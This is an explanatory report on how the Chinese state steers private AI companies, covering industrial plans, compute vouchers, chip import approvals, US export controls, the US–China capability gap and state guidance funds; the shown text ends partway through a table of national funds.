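# How the Chinese state aligns private AI firms, and what that means for national strategy and frontier model governance

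## Who are China's AI firms, and what does the state want from them?

Most of China's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models come from private companies. The ruling Communist Party sets industrial priorities, and ministries and local governments approve the companies' services, subsidise their computing power and buy some of their products. Officials do not usually choose the research projects or employ the researchers. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the arrangement with an official slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Central planners, provinces and cities provide electricity, data centres, trained engineers and a protected market for Chinese chips, while the companies compete with one another.

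How closely China's AI companies follow the state matters for predicting which models they will release, what safety rules those models will meet, and whether a promise by the Chinese government would bind developers.

### State alignment

State alignment means matching a firm's investment, products and conduct to the priorities of the Chinese party-state, which is the Communist Party and the government it directs. "Alignment" has an unrelated sense in AI safety, where it refers to the technical problem of making AI systems follow human intentions.

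State priorities reach a firm in three ways: command, dependence and anticipation. With command, an authority orders, forbids or punishes something, as regulators did when they fined and restrained the big internet companies between 2020 and 2022. Dependence works through things that a firm needs and the state controls. For example, a start-up that wants subsidised computing time from a city government has a good reason to work on whatever that city subsidises, even without an order. With anticipation, managers guess where policy is heading and act before anyone asks. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) calls this "proactive alignment" and argues that it has become normal for Chinese technology companies since the crackdown ended.

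In practice the routes are hard to separate. In January 2025 the US government put the model developer Zhipu on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence. Zhipu then trained models entirely on Huawei processors. Nye and Sun count this as proactive alignment, because no Chinese directive required it. But Zhipu had also lost its ordinary access to American chips. And Charles Sun, writing alone in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on Chinese technology policy, noted that compatibility with domestic hardware had become a de facto requirement for large public contracts. Necessity, dependence and anticipation all pushed Zhipu towards domestic chips, and an outsider cannot say how much each contributed.

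### The firms

Four internet platforms have the most money and the most users. Alibaba, an online shopping and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging and payment app, and ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and created TikTok. Baidu runs a search engine and entered the chatbot market early, with Ernie Bot in 2023. Private founders built all four, and all but ByteDance are publicly traded. Each pays for its AI work from an existing business, which helps it sustain that work but also gives the state more to threaten.

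Huawei has never listed its shares and describes itself as owned by its employees. It started in telecommunications equipment and now makes its own AI models, though it matters more as a supplier. According to Yu, it offers everything a developer needs: Ascend AI chips, cloud services, a development platform and CANN, its alternative to the software layer Nvidia provides with its chips. Because Huawei also makes models, a Chinese laboratory that wants to do without American hardware may well end up buying from a competitor.

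Then there are the younger companies whose main product is the model itself:

- DeepSeek grew out of the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer. As of early 2026, by Nye and Sun's account, trading profits had paid for all of it and it had taken no foreign venture capital.
- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, began as a spin-out from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It sold shares to the public around the start of 2026.
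- MiniMax went public at about the same time.
- Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in the DigiChina collection, expected it to follow the other two onto the stock market.

China has many more AI companies than these nine. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens with competitive models, including some better known for other businesses. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household gadgets, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to models. Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. Gul sees the number of companies as a strength because China stays in the race if one or two fail. Having so many also means that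 Beijing does not have to pick a champion, although it does have to supervise or win over many companies.

The firms above are private in the loose sense that their daily business is under private control, though the state may hold small stakes in them. During the crackdown, state entities acquired board seats at some technology companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy.

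### How far behind the frontier

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In late 2026 the most capable models are American, and most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind them. These estimates vary considerably, partly because they measure different things.

The most recent figures are the least favourable to China. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a column on the widening gap, cites the testing company Artificial Analysis's ranking as of 8 December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Chinese models had also lost their price advantage. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57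 at $1.01.

Some of that widening comes from Artificial Analysis having revised its index to give more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complex tasks that a model must carry out as an agent. Chinese models do worse on both. The rest comes from a burst of American releases. In a little over a month, the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one.

Only two months earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had reported a gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is state-run, but another source also found the gap narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial data company's research arm, put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A single model release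 can change such figures considerably. By comparison, MiniMax-M4 scored about 28 percent below the leader on the December index.

Measures in months are steadier, since they show how long ago the leaders reached the same level. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at nine months. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but its figure is close to Epoch's long-run average, which makes it more credible.

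Huxiu and Ahmed both blame part of the trouble on American chip controls and an American effort to stop distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers have relied on distillation to keep up, blocking it would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to their engineers' talent.

Many Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models from any country trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, on Epoch AI's (2026) index. A model four months behind the best is good enough for most of what a factory or a hospital would want to do with it, and this has shaped Chinese policy.

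### Who decides what

The party leadership sets the direction. The Politburo, its inner circle, held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. At the second, Xi Jinping urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (as translated in Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*). Ministries turn phrases like this into plans, and local governments, competing with their neighbours, turn the plans into subsidies, buildings and their own targets. Liaoning, a province of heavy industry in the north-east, responded to the national programme by promising an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

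The lead agency for AI policy has changed more than once. In the Carnegie Endowment's account, the science ministry ran AI policy in the first years after 2017, when the government mostly wanted growth. The internet regulator took over during the crackdown. The economic planners gained ground after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Chinese leaders saw that their own companies had fallen behind. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the regulator and ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures on a Chinese regulation affects budgets and careers. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, gave the NDRC overall coordination of the main AI programme in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025).

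| Authority | Role in AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership (Central Committee, Politburo, Xi Jinping) | Sets priorities that all other bodies must follow | Approved the outline of priorities for 2026–2030 in October 2025 |
| State Council | Acts as the cabinet and issues national plans | The 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI Plus" plan |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates between ministries | Coordinates AI Plus |
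| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Oversees manufacturing and telecommunications, and promotes the use of models in industry | Ordered large models into key industries in June 2025, as Johnson reports |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data and generative AI services | Keeps the register in which providers file their algorithms |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds and organises research | Led work on the 2017 plan |
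| Ministry of Commerce | Administers controls on technology exports | Controls cover the algorithms behind ByteDance's apps |
| Provinces and cities | Pay for computing, research institutes and start-ups | Beijing's municipal government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 |

Under a rule the Carnegie Endowment proposes for predicting policy, China's leaders loosen control and pursue growth when they feel technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 upset this pattern because confidence in the technology rose while the economy stayed weak. The wide technological gap of December 2026 is a new test of the rule, which predicts that Beijing should loosen its control over AI companies.

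### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Officials then thought of AI as a set of specific applications, such as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. The plan brought funding but few rules. Cities built research parks, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent invested heavily, both to support the government's goals and to pursue their own.

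"AI Plus" began as a slogan modelled on an earlier "Internet Plus" campaign. In mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment still called it a policy meme, a rallying cry that assigned no duties to anyone. That changed in August 2025, when the State Council issued a text covering six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for the economy and society to have "fully entered" a new intelligent stage by 2035. The State Council attached no formula for measuring penetration, so officials will have some freedom to declare success. It also set no target for how capable a Chinese model should be or where it should rank.

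The rest of the plan covers how to achieve its goals. The State Council promised support for domestic AI chips, shared computing, long-term "patient" capital and government procurement. In a section on open source that is unusually concrete for a document of this type, it said universities should count open-source contributions towards students' course credit and teachers' assessments. Abroad, China would treat AI as an "international public good" and help poorer countries use it.

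The five-year plan for 2026–2030 put the same programme at the centre of national policy. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the party's Central Committee first approves a list of priorities for such plans, and the national parliament then turns the list into a detailed outline. Parliament passed this outline on 12 March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. Triolo, also writing in the DigiChina collection, argues that AI has gone from one priority among many to the organising idea of industrial policy. He adds that five-year plans long ago stopped being Soviet-style plans and now serve as high-level guidance.

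The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's full English translation, promises companies more influence and support, along with more oversight. Under a chapter on giving firms the leading role in innovation, the government will let them take part in national decisions on science and give leading firms more freedom to choose their technical route and partners on state projects. Under another chapter, the state will buy computing services and lower the price of computing for smaller businesses, within a hardware and software system that China controls. A third commits the government to stronger algorithm registration and security assessment.

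China's planners see the emergency in chips rather than AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that Beijing pledged "extraordinary measures" for AI and quantum technology, a phrase that press coverage emphasized. In the EUCLERA translation, which uses the word "unconventional", the measures appear in a passage on weak points in China's supply chains, including integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments and basic software. The next passage, on frontier research, covers AI in more ordinary language.

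In the annual government work report of March 2026, the leadership also endorsed open source. It claimed that Chinese models had "spearheaded" the global open-source ecosystem and promised support for open-source AI communities. DeepSeek had released its R1 model a year earlier under a licence that lets anyone use it for almost anything, and Nye and Sun say that the work report merely formalised a course the company had already taken. Sun adds in a separate comment that when computing power is scarce, it makes commercial sense to give the model away and compete on efficiency. The government has encouraged openness but not required it, and Chorzempa points out that nothing in the plan stops a company such as Alibaba from closing its models again.

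Together, the documents show fairly clearly what Beijing wants from the companies. It wants them to get AI into ordinary use across the economy quickly, rely less on American technology, build products that the rest of the world adopts, and remain under political control while they do so. Specialists disagree about whether Beijing has a larger ambition beyond these aims.

### Diffusion or general intelligence?

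American AI companies talk openly about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. A common view is that China's government cares instead about diffusion, the spread of useful AI through the economy, and is content to stay a few months behind the frontier. Gul treats this as a familiar difference between the two countries. Johnson thinks it is a serious misreading, and that AGI has been a Chinese state goal for years.

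The official texts offer considerable support for the diffusion view. Every numerical target in AI Plus is about adoption. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who helped edit the DigiChina collection, notes that the 2026 work report does not mention AGI, while the five-year plan encourages only the exploration of "pathways" towards it. She infers that Beijing regards AGI as a respectable subject for long-term research that belongs in a five-year plan but not an annual one. She also notes that the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates as "general-purpose AI", and she thinks it refers more to a tool's range of uses than to a humanlike mind.

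Johnson draws on a longer record. He notes that the 2017 plan lists "general artificial intelligence" models and theory among its research subjects. In 2020 the Beijing city government, with backing from the science and education ministries, helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", with pooled computing and public training data, and Shanghai began a programme on several branches of AGI in April 2025. Executives also talk about AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called it a certainty and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Johnson sees diffusion and frontier research as parts of one strategy, in which widespread use brings in money and political legitimacy, and breakthroughs bring independence from the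 United States.

The Chinese state does support AGI research, though some of the evidence for this is stronger than the rest. The Beijing institute is strong evidence because public bodies founded it for that stated purpose. It also weakens Costigan's point about language, because the institute clearly uses the same Chinese term to mean something humanlike. Costigan omits a second relevant passage in the five-year plan, in a box on brain science, where the government commits to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

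Other items on Johnson's list are much weaker evidence. He treats Xi's 2018 speech as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, though he concedes that Xi did not use the term. He cites competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia with "general artificial intelligence" in their titles, but these were contests for applications, which suggests that local officials use the phrase loosely for any large model. His reading of AI Plus is the least convincing. The plan's targets are for devices and agents, which he links to AGI by calling them "applied AGI". A country could reach 90 percent penetration with phone assistants that fall well short of general intelligence.

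Wanting AGI is also different from wanting to reach it first. Chorzempa interprets the five-year plan's military metaphors, and its talk of winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition", as signs of a race. In the EUCLERA translation, the quoted phrase comes from the opening chapter, which is about China's situation in general rather than AI in particular. None of the national texts from 2025 and 2026 sets a date for AGI or a level of capability that would count as reaching it. The texts therefore give weak support to the idea that China is racing to AGI, but they don't rule it out, since a government might keep such a programme quiet.

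The two sides are closer on the main point than their headlines suggest. Costigan accepts that Beijing regards AGI as worth pursuing, and Johnson accepts that diffusion is half of the strategy. They would differ over what happens when the two aims compete for resources, as they do while advanced chips are scarce. A chip running a hospital's chatbot can't be used at the same time to train a larger model. How the state divides its computing power between these uses would be better evidence of its priorities than the wording of its plans.

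## How does the state steer computing power and chips?

China's AI companies lack advanced chips, though they have plenty of engineers and electricity, and the biggest also have plenty of cash. Alibaba held RMB 488 billion in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September 2026, according to 凤凰网's news report on its results, *阿里三季度财报* (2026). Yet its chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that demand for computing power still exceeded supply. Wu expects the shortage to last about two more years, according to 凤凰网's report on Tencent's spending, *腾讯被曝削减亏损业务 为明年采购芯片和扩充算力腾资源* (2026).

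According to the same report, some Chinese computing centres are partly idle, yet companies can't find large clusters of chips with fast memory and fast connections between them. Training a big model means splitting the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a thousand chips scattered among ten half-empty centres can't replace a thousand in one building.

Chinese companies get their computing power from four main sources: Chinese-made chips, legally imported foreign chips, smuggled foreign chips, and computing power rented abroad. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a researcher who estimates that the first three each supply about a third of the capacity inside China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented computing power abroad makes up a quarter of China's total, according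 to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a republished Fortune commentary. If both estimates are about right, each of the four sources supplies about a quarter, though the smuggling figure is the least certain.

This scarcity gives Chinese officials leverage. They can subsidise computing for start-ups that could not otherwise afford it, and decide whether large firms like Alibaba may import the chips they want.

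### What US controls deny Chinese companies

American companies have needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and for three years officials refused these licences by default. In December 2025 President Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until Nvidia introduced its Blackwell generation in late 2024. Washington still restricts sales of Blackwell and newer chips.

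Chinese companies could get round much of this by renting computing power. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in data centres in South-East Asia, so the chips never entered China. One industry insider told Chinese reporters that ByteDance might rent 60 to 70 percent of its computing power, though ByteDance has published no figure.

In November 2026 the US government moved against renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said its new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get round limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main terms, which took effect on 19 November:

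- Anyone shipping advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. This applies anywhere in the world.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them, which is small for training a leading model.
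- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies operating there.
- Chinese chip designers will find it harder to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

The rule has a gap, as ChinaTechNews points out. It controls shipments of hardware but does not directly license the renting of computing time, and it depends on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers. A bill that would let the Commerce Department license these rentals passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 but has not passed the Senate.

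### Data centres in the west and a national network

China's largest computing programme, "Eastern Data, Western Compute", predates ChatGPT. The NDRC and three other agencies launched it in February 2022 as a plan for eight national computing hubs. Most of China's data and customers are in the crowded east, while the west has cheap land, wind and sunshine. Under the programme, eastern companies send work to data centres in places such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. This suits storage and much of model training, which can tolerate short delays, but is less suitable for chatbots or payment systems because signals take time to cross the country.

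The industry ministry, MIIT, is now trying to connect the separate computing centres. In February 2026 it set out plans for "national computing interconnection nodes", which should let a customer in one city find and use spare capacity in another. If the network works, it will put some of the idle centres to use, but it can't upgrade older chips or add fast memory to centres that lack it.

The state influences where companies build and whom they connect to, but the big platforms buy or rent enormous amounts of computing power with their own money. Nye and Sun therefore overstate the state's control when they describe the programme, the nodes and local subsidies as parts of a state monopoly over computing, in which official decisions matter more than private capital. The imbalance between state influence and private spending is clearest in the vouchers.

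### Who needs a compute voucher?

A compute voucher is a local government subsidy that pays part or all of a company's bill for rented computing power. The company usually can't spend the money on anything else. Nye and Sun describe cities distributing vouchers through computing centres that the government has invested in, so the subsidy also brings those centres customers.

In March 2025 Shenzhen gave more than 40 companies a total of nearly RMB 200 million in vouchers for training models. The companies all worked on AI or on "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The average was therefore below RMB 5 million, and the largest grants reached RMB 10 million.

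If a high-end chip rents for RMB 15 an hour, Shenzhen's largest voucher, worth RMB 10 million, pays for about 670,000 chip-hours, or 76 chips running continuously for a year. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, not counting any failed experiments. The voucher would have covered about a quarter of that run. For a robotics start-up training a much smaller model, it could pay for a year's work.

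Shanghai followed in July 2025 with a bigger scheme, announcing RMB 6 billion in compute vouchers, RMB 3 billion for using models and RMB 1 billion for data. The compute vouchers can cover up to 100 percent of a qualifying company's rental bill. These are the sums on offer, whereas Shenzhen's figure is for vouchers it had already distributed. Nye and Sun list the eligible fields as including AI chips, embodied intelligence, brain-computer interfaces and AI for science, and note that they closely match the central leadership's priorities. A start-up making robot hands would therefore qualify more easily than one making AI companions or video filters.

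| Who is spending | On what | RMB billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Training vouchers, March 2025 | Nearly 0.2 |
| Shanghai | Compute vouchers, announced July 2025 | 6 |
| Tencent | Capital spending, January to September 2026 | 166 |
| Alibaba | Cloud and AI infrastructure, three-year plan from February 2025 | 380 |
| ByteDance | Capital spending in 2026, an outsider's estimate | 450 |

Alibaba's planned spending averages almost RMB 350 million a day, which would match Shenzhen's voucher budget in about 14 hours and Shanghai's in 17 days. Alibaba is spending faster than planned, with capital expenditure of more than RMB 118 billion in two quarters of 2026, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Some of the increase reflects higher component prices, so the money buys less than it would have a year ago.

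Vouchers will not change Alibaba's research plans, but Nye and Sun regard its RMB 380 billion investment plan as alignment with the state, because Alibaba announced it a week after Xi Jinping met technology executives in February 2025. But Alibaba also had a good commercial reason to invest, since its cloud customers were ordering AI servers faster than it could install them.

Model developers such as Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot fall in between. A grant the size of Shenzhen's wouldn't cover their computing bills, though a scheme like Shanghai's might help. They also have private backers. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in The Wire China, notes that Alibaba has reportedly invested in all three, partly by giving them credits for its cloud services. The credits tie the start-ups to Alibaba much as a voucher ties a smaller company to a city's priorities.

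Vouchers therefore matter most to young companies that rent their computing power and haven't settled on a product, because free computing in a favoured field can determine what they work on. Most of China's leading models come from companies that have outgrown this kind of help, and the state influences those companies in a different way.

### Limiting Nvidia to make room for Chinese chips

Washington allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, but Beijing did not let the chips in. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the following May that the company had earned nothing from H200s in China and didn't know whether Beijing would allow any imports. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives two reasons for the delay. Officials feared that a flood of American processors would hold back China's own chip industry, and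 they said foreign chips could be a cybersecurity risk.

By July the shortage had become bad enough that Beijing eased its restrictions slightly. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why, then wait for approval. The total might be below 200,000, while a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell chips. TechNews' *中國擬有條件放寬輝達 AI 晶片採購禁令，實際數量可能不及市場需求一半* (2026) reported that the permitted number might meet less than half of demand.

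Companies allowed to buy H200s could use them only to train models, according to 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*. For inference, which means running a finished model for its users, they had to use Chinese chips. This is a sensible way to divide a small supply, because Chinese chips are weakest at training, while many can handle inference well enough. The rule also guarantees Huawei and its Chinese rivals a market that grows as people use AI more. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to relieve the training bottleneck temporarily and had not given up on self-sufficiency.

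Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, with officials in Washington and Beijing scrutinising the trade. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

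Import approval is a much stronger form of control than a subsidy. A company that turns down a voucher loses some money, but without import approval it can't legally bring in the chips at all, however rich it is. Officials also learn from the applications what each developer intends to build. Companies that want large public contracts must already make their products work on Chinese hardware.

### How far have DeepSeek and Zhipu moved to Huawei?

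The claim that a Chinese model "runs on Huawei" can mean several things. The easiest is adapting a finished model to answer users on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training a model on them is much harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and engineers can't rely on Nvidia's software, which most of them know. A developer may also split its training between Ascend and Nvidia chips.

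Zhipu has gone further than DeepSeek in adopting Huawei's chips, though not as far as some accounts suggest. The best-supported example is GLM-Image, an image generator from January 2026. China's *Securities Times* reported that Zhipu trained it entirely on Huawei's Ascend processors, using Huawei's MindSpore software.

Nye and Sun write that Zhipu trained GLM-5, its large language model from February 2026, entirely on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips. Their source is NxCode, a third-party website, not Zhipu. The claim is only a possibility on this evidence, but it would be important if true, because it would mean that a Chinese company had trained a large, competitive language model without American hardware.

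EconoTimes relays a report that Zhipu has delayed its next model because of the latest US restrictions. A developer that trained everything on Huawei chips inside China should be little affected by a rule about renting American chips abroad, so the delay suggests that Zhipu still depends on foreign hardware. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same rule affects how Chinese chips are made, and Zhipu also needs computing power to serve its customers.

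DeepSeek started out with American chips. Its parent, High-Flyer, spent RMB 1.2 billion between 2019 and 2021 and stockpiled about 10,000 advanced processors before the US controls began. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to meet earlier US rules.

DeepSeek moved closer to Huawei with V4, released in 2026. It gave Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, early access to the model, and Zhang writes that V4 has reportedly been adapted to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. On training, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, a market research company, says only that DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some of it. In July, Beijing told DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy H200s, which suggests that Ascend chips don't meet all of DeepSeek's needs. Zhang expects a planned investment by a state fund to push the company further towards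 domestic hardware.

Other companies may overtake both of them. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul reported. Alibaba is training the next generation of Qwen on processors from T-Head, its chip subsidiary, and Wu expects these to handle the largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. If they do, Alibaba, one of the country's leading developers, will be able to train without Nvidia or Huawei.

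### Delays and slower growth in November 2026

Tencent reported its quarterly results on 18 November, two days after the US government made its new rule public. Its president, Martin Lau, said the company faced limits on both its own and its rented computing power. The next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's main model, might therefore take longer, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026) reports that Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months.

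Tencent had enough customers, and growth in its cloud revenue rose to 35 percent. It was also spending heavily, with capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 up 179 percent on the year before and almost equal to the previous three years combined. A person close to the company told a Chinese newspaper that Tencent planned to cut some loss-making businesses to pay for more chips. Tencent has not commented.

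A day later, Alibaba reported that revenue from its cloud and computing business had grown by 53 percent in the quarter, to RMB 61 billion. Wu set a growth target of 30 to 45 percent for the next financial year, with growth above 50 percent returning in 2028. He said the company might also lower its long-term goal for data centres, which 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) gives as more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. Caixin describes the growth target as a cut in expectations, while Yicai says it "remains" at 30 to 45 percent. In both accounts, Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly next year than it does now.

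A cloud business growing by 30 percent is not in crisis, but at Alibaba's current size, every ten percentage points of lost growth means about RMB 24 billion less revenue a year. Analysts at Mizuho, a Japanese bank, regarded the setback as a delay and raised their price target for the shares. They thought a shortage of computing power might even raise Alibaba's profit margins, since customers pay more when supply is short. Smaller model developers would be among the customers paying those higher prices.

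### How much of this is Washington's doing?

Most of the bad news in November came from Washington. Beijing had tolerated overseas renting, but the US government restricted it, and within three days both Tencent and Alibaba had told investors to expect less. Lau said an American embargo would slow AI down but that Chinese suppliers would catch up, according to 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Chinese executives have a reason to blame Washington in public, since it is safer than blaming Beijing, but in this case the timing supports their account.

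But the companies would have been less exposed if Beijing had let them buy more H200s earlier. ChinaTechNews reports that US officials had approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by the time a congressional committee released the licence records in November. Chinese officials had been considering a total below 200,000.

If the licences were all for H200s and the buyers wanted every one, Chinese policy would have kept out about 700,000 chips, or roughly a third as much AI computing power as the country already had. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. That puts China's total at the equivalent of about two million H100s, and an H200 is about as fast as an H100, with more memory. The real loss is probably a good deal smaller, because companies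 often seek licences for more chips than they will buy, and they could install some of the chips abroad.

Beijing's chip policy is also somewhat inconsistent. One part of the government restricts legal purchases of American chips, while the Ministry of State Security has made evading US controls a national priority, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by ChinaTechNews. The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders want the computing power now but don't want Chinese companies to become dependent on Nvidia for it.

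The two governments' policies also reinforce each other. Chinese chips are scarce partly because the country has trouble making high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced processors, and American controls cover much of the equipment for both. Beijing adds to the shortage by reserving inference for Chinese chips, which increases demand for them. Without American controls, Chinese companies would be buying Blackwells rather than negotiating over H200s. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls have given it a much better argument for making companies bear the burden of developing one.

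Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study from December 2026, estimates how American policy could change the gap in computing power between the two countries. If Washington enforces its rules strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, the United States would have 12 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies could use at home and abroad, instead of six times. By 2030 the gap would depend mostly on how fast Chinese factories expand, and would range from five times if they expand quickly to 17 times if they expand slowly. If Washington instead makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the gap in 2030 would be between three and five times. Success in making chips could therefore offset much of the effect of strict American controls, but it would take several years, and companies such as Tencent need computing power to train models before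 then.

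## Where do the money and the customers come from?

Unlike Alibaba and Tencent, companies that only make models have no other business to pay for their computing power. They usually spend much more than they earn, so they need investors. Some of those investors are state bodies, and others are private firms that put money into state-sponsored funds. Government offices and state-owned companies also buy AI systems.

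### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund is a state-sponsored investment fund meant to draw private capital into priority industries. A sponsor, such as a ministry, province or city, contributes part of the money. A management company raises the rest from state enterprises, banks and private investors, then chooses which companies to back. Each company sells the fund a minority stake. Unlike a subsidy, the stake gives the state a share in the company's profits or losses.

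The money often comes with conditions. The sponsor decides which industries the fund may invest in. Many local sponsors have also required managers to invest a multiple of the government's contribution in the sponsor's own area. If a city pays RMB 20 million into a fund of RMB 100 million and sets the multiple at 1.5, the manager must invest RMB 30 million in companies that operate there. A start-up may therefore open an office in the city or move its headquarters there to qualify. In January 2025 the State Council's General Office told local governments not to set up funds just to lure businesses, and encouraged them to reduce or drop these requirements.

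*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a legal study of how the state deals with private AI companies, explains why local priorities still differ. Officials win promotion partly by producing measurable growth in fields the leadership cares about, so each area builds on what it already has. Shandong supports humanoid robots because of its long history of manufacturing, while Guizhou's cool climate and cheap hydropower attract data centres.

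Guidance funds make many small investments. Between 2000 and 2023, funds at all levels of government invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies through more than 20,000 deals. These figures come from economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research and are cited in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the American cybersecurity company Recorded Future. The average deal was about $9 million, enough to keep a young company going but far too little to train a leading model today.

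### The national funds

The central government also runs much larger funds. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, has invested in chip companies since 2014.

| Fund | Date | Size, RMB billion |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 2014 | 139 |
| Big Fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 |
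| National venture capital guidance fund | Announced March 2025 | 1,000 (target) |

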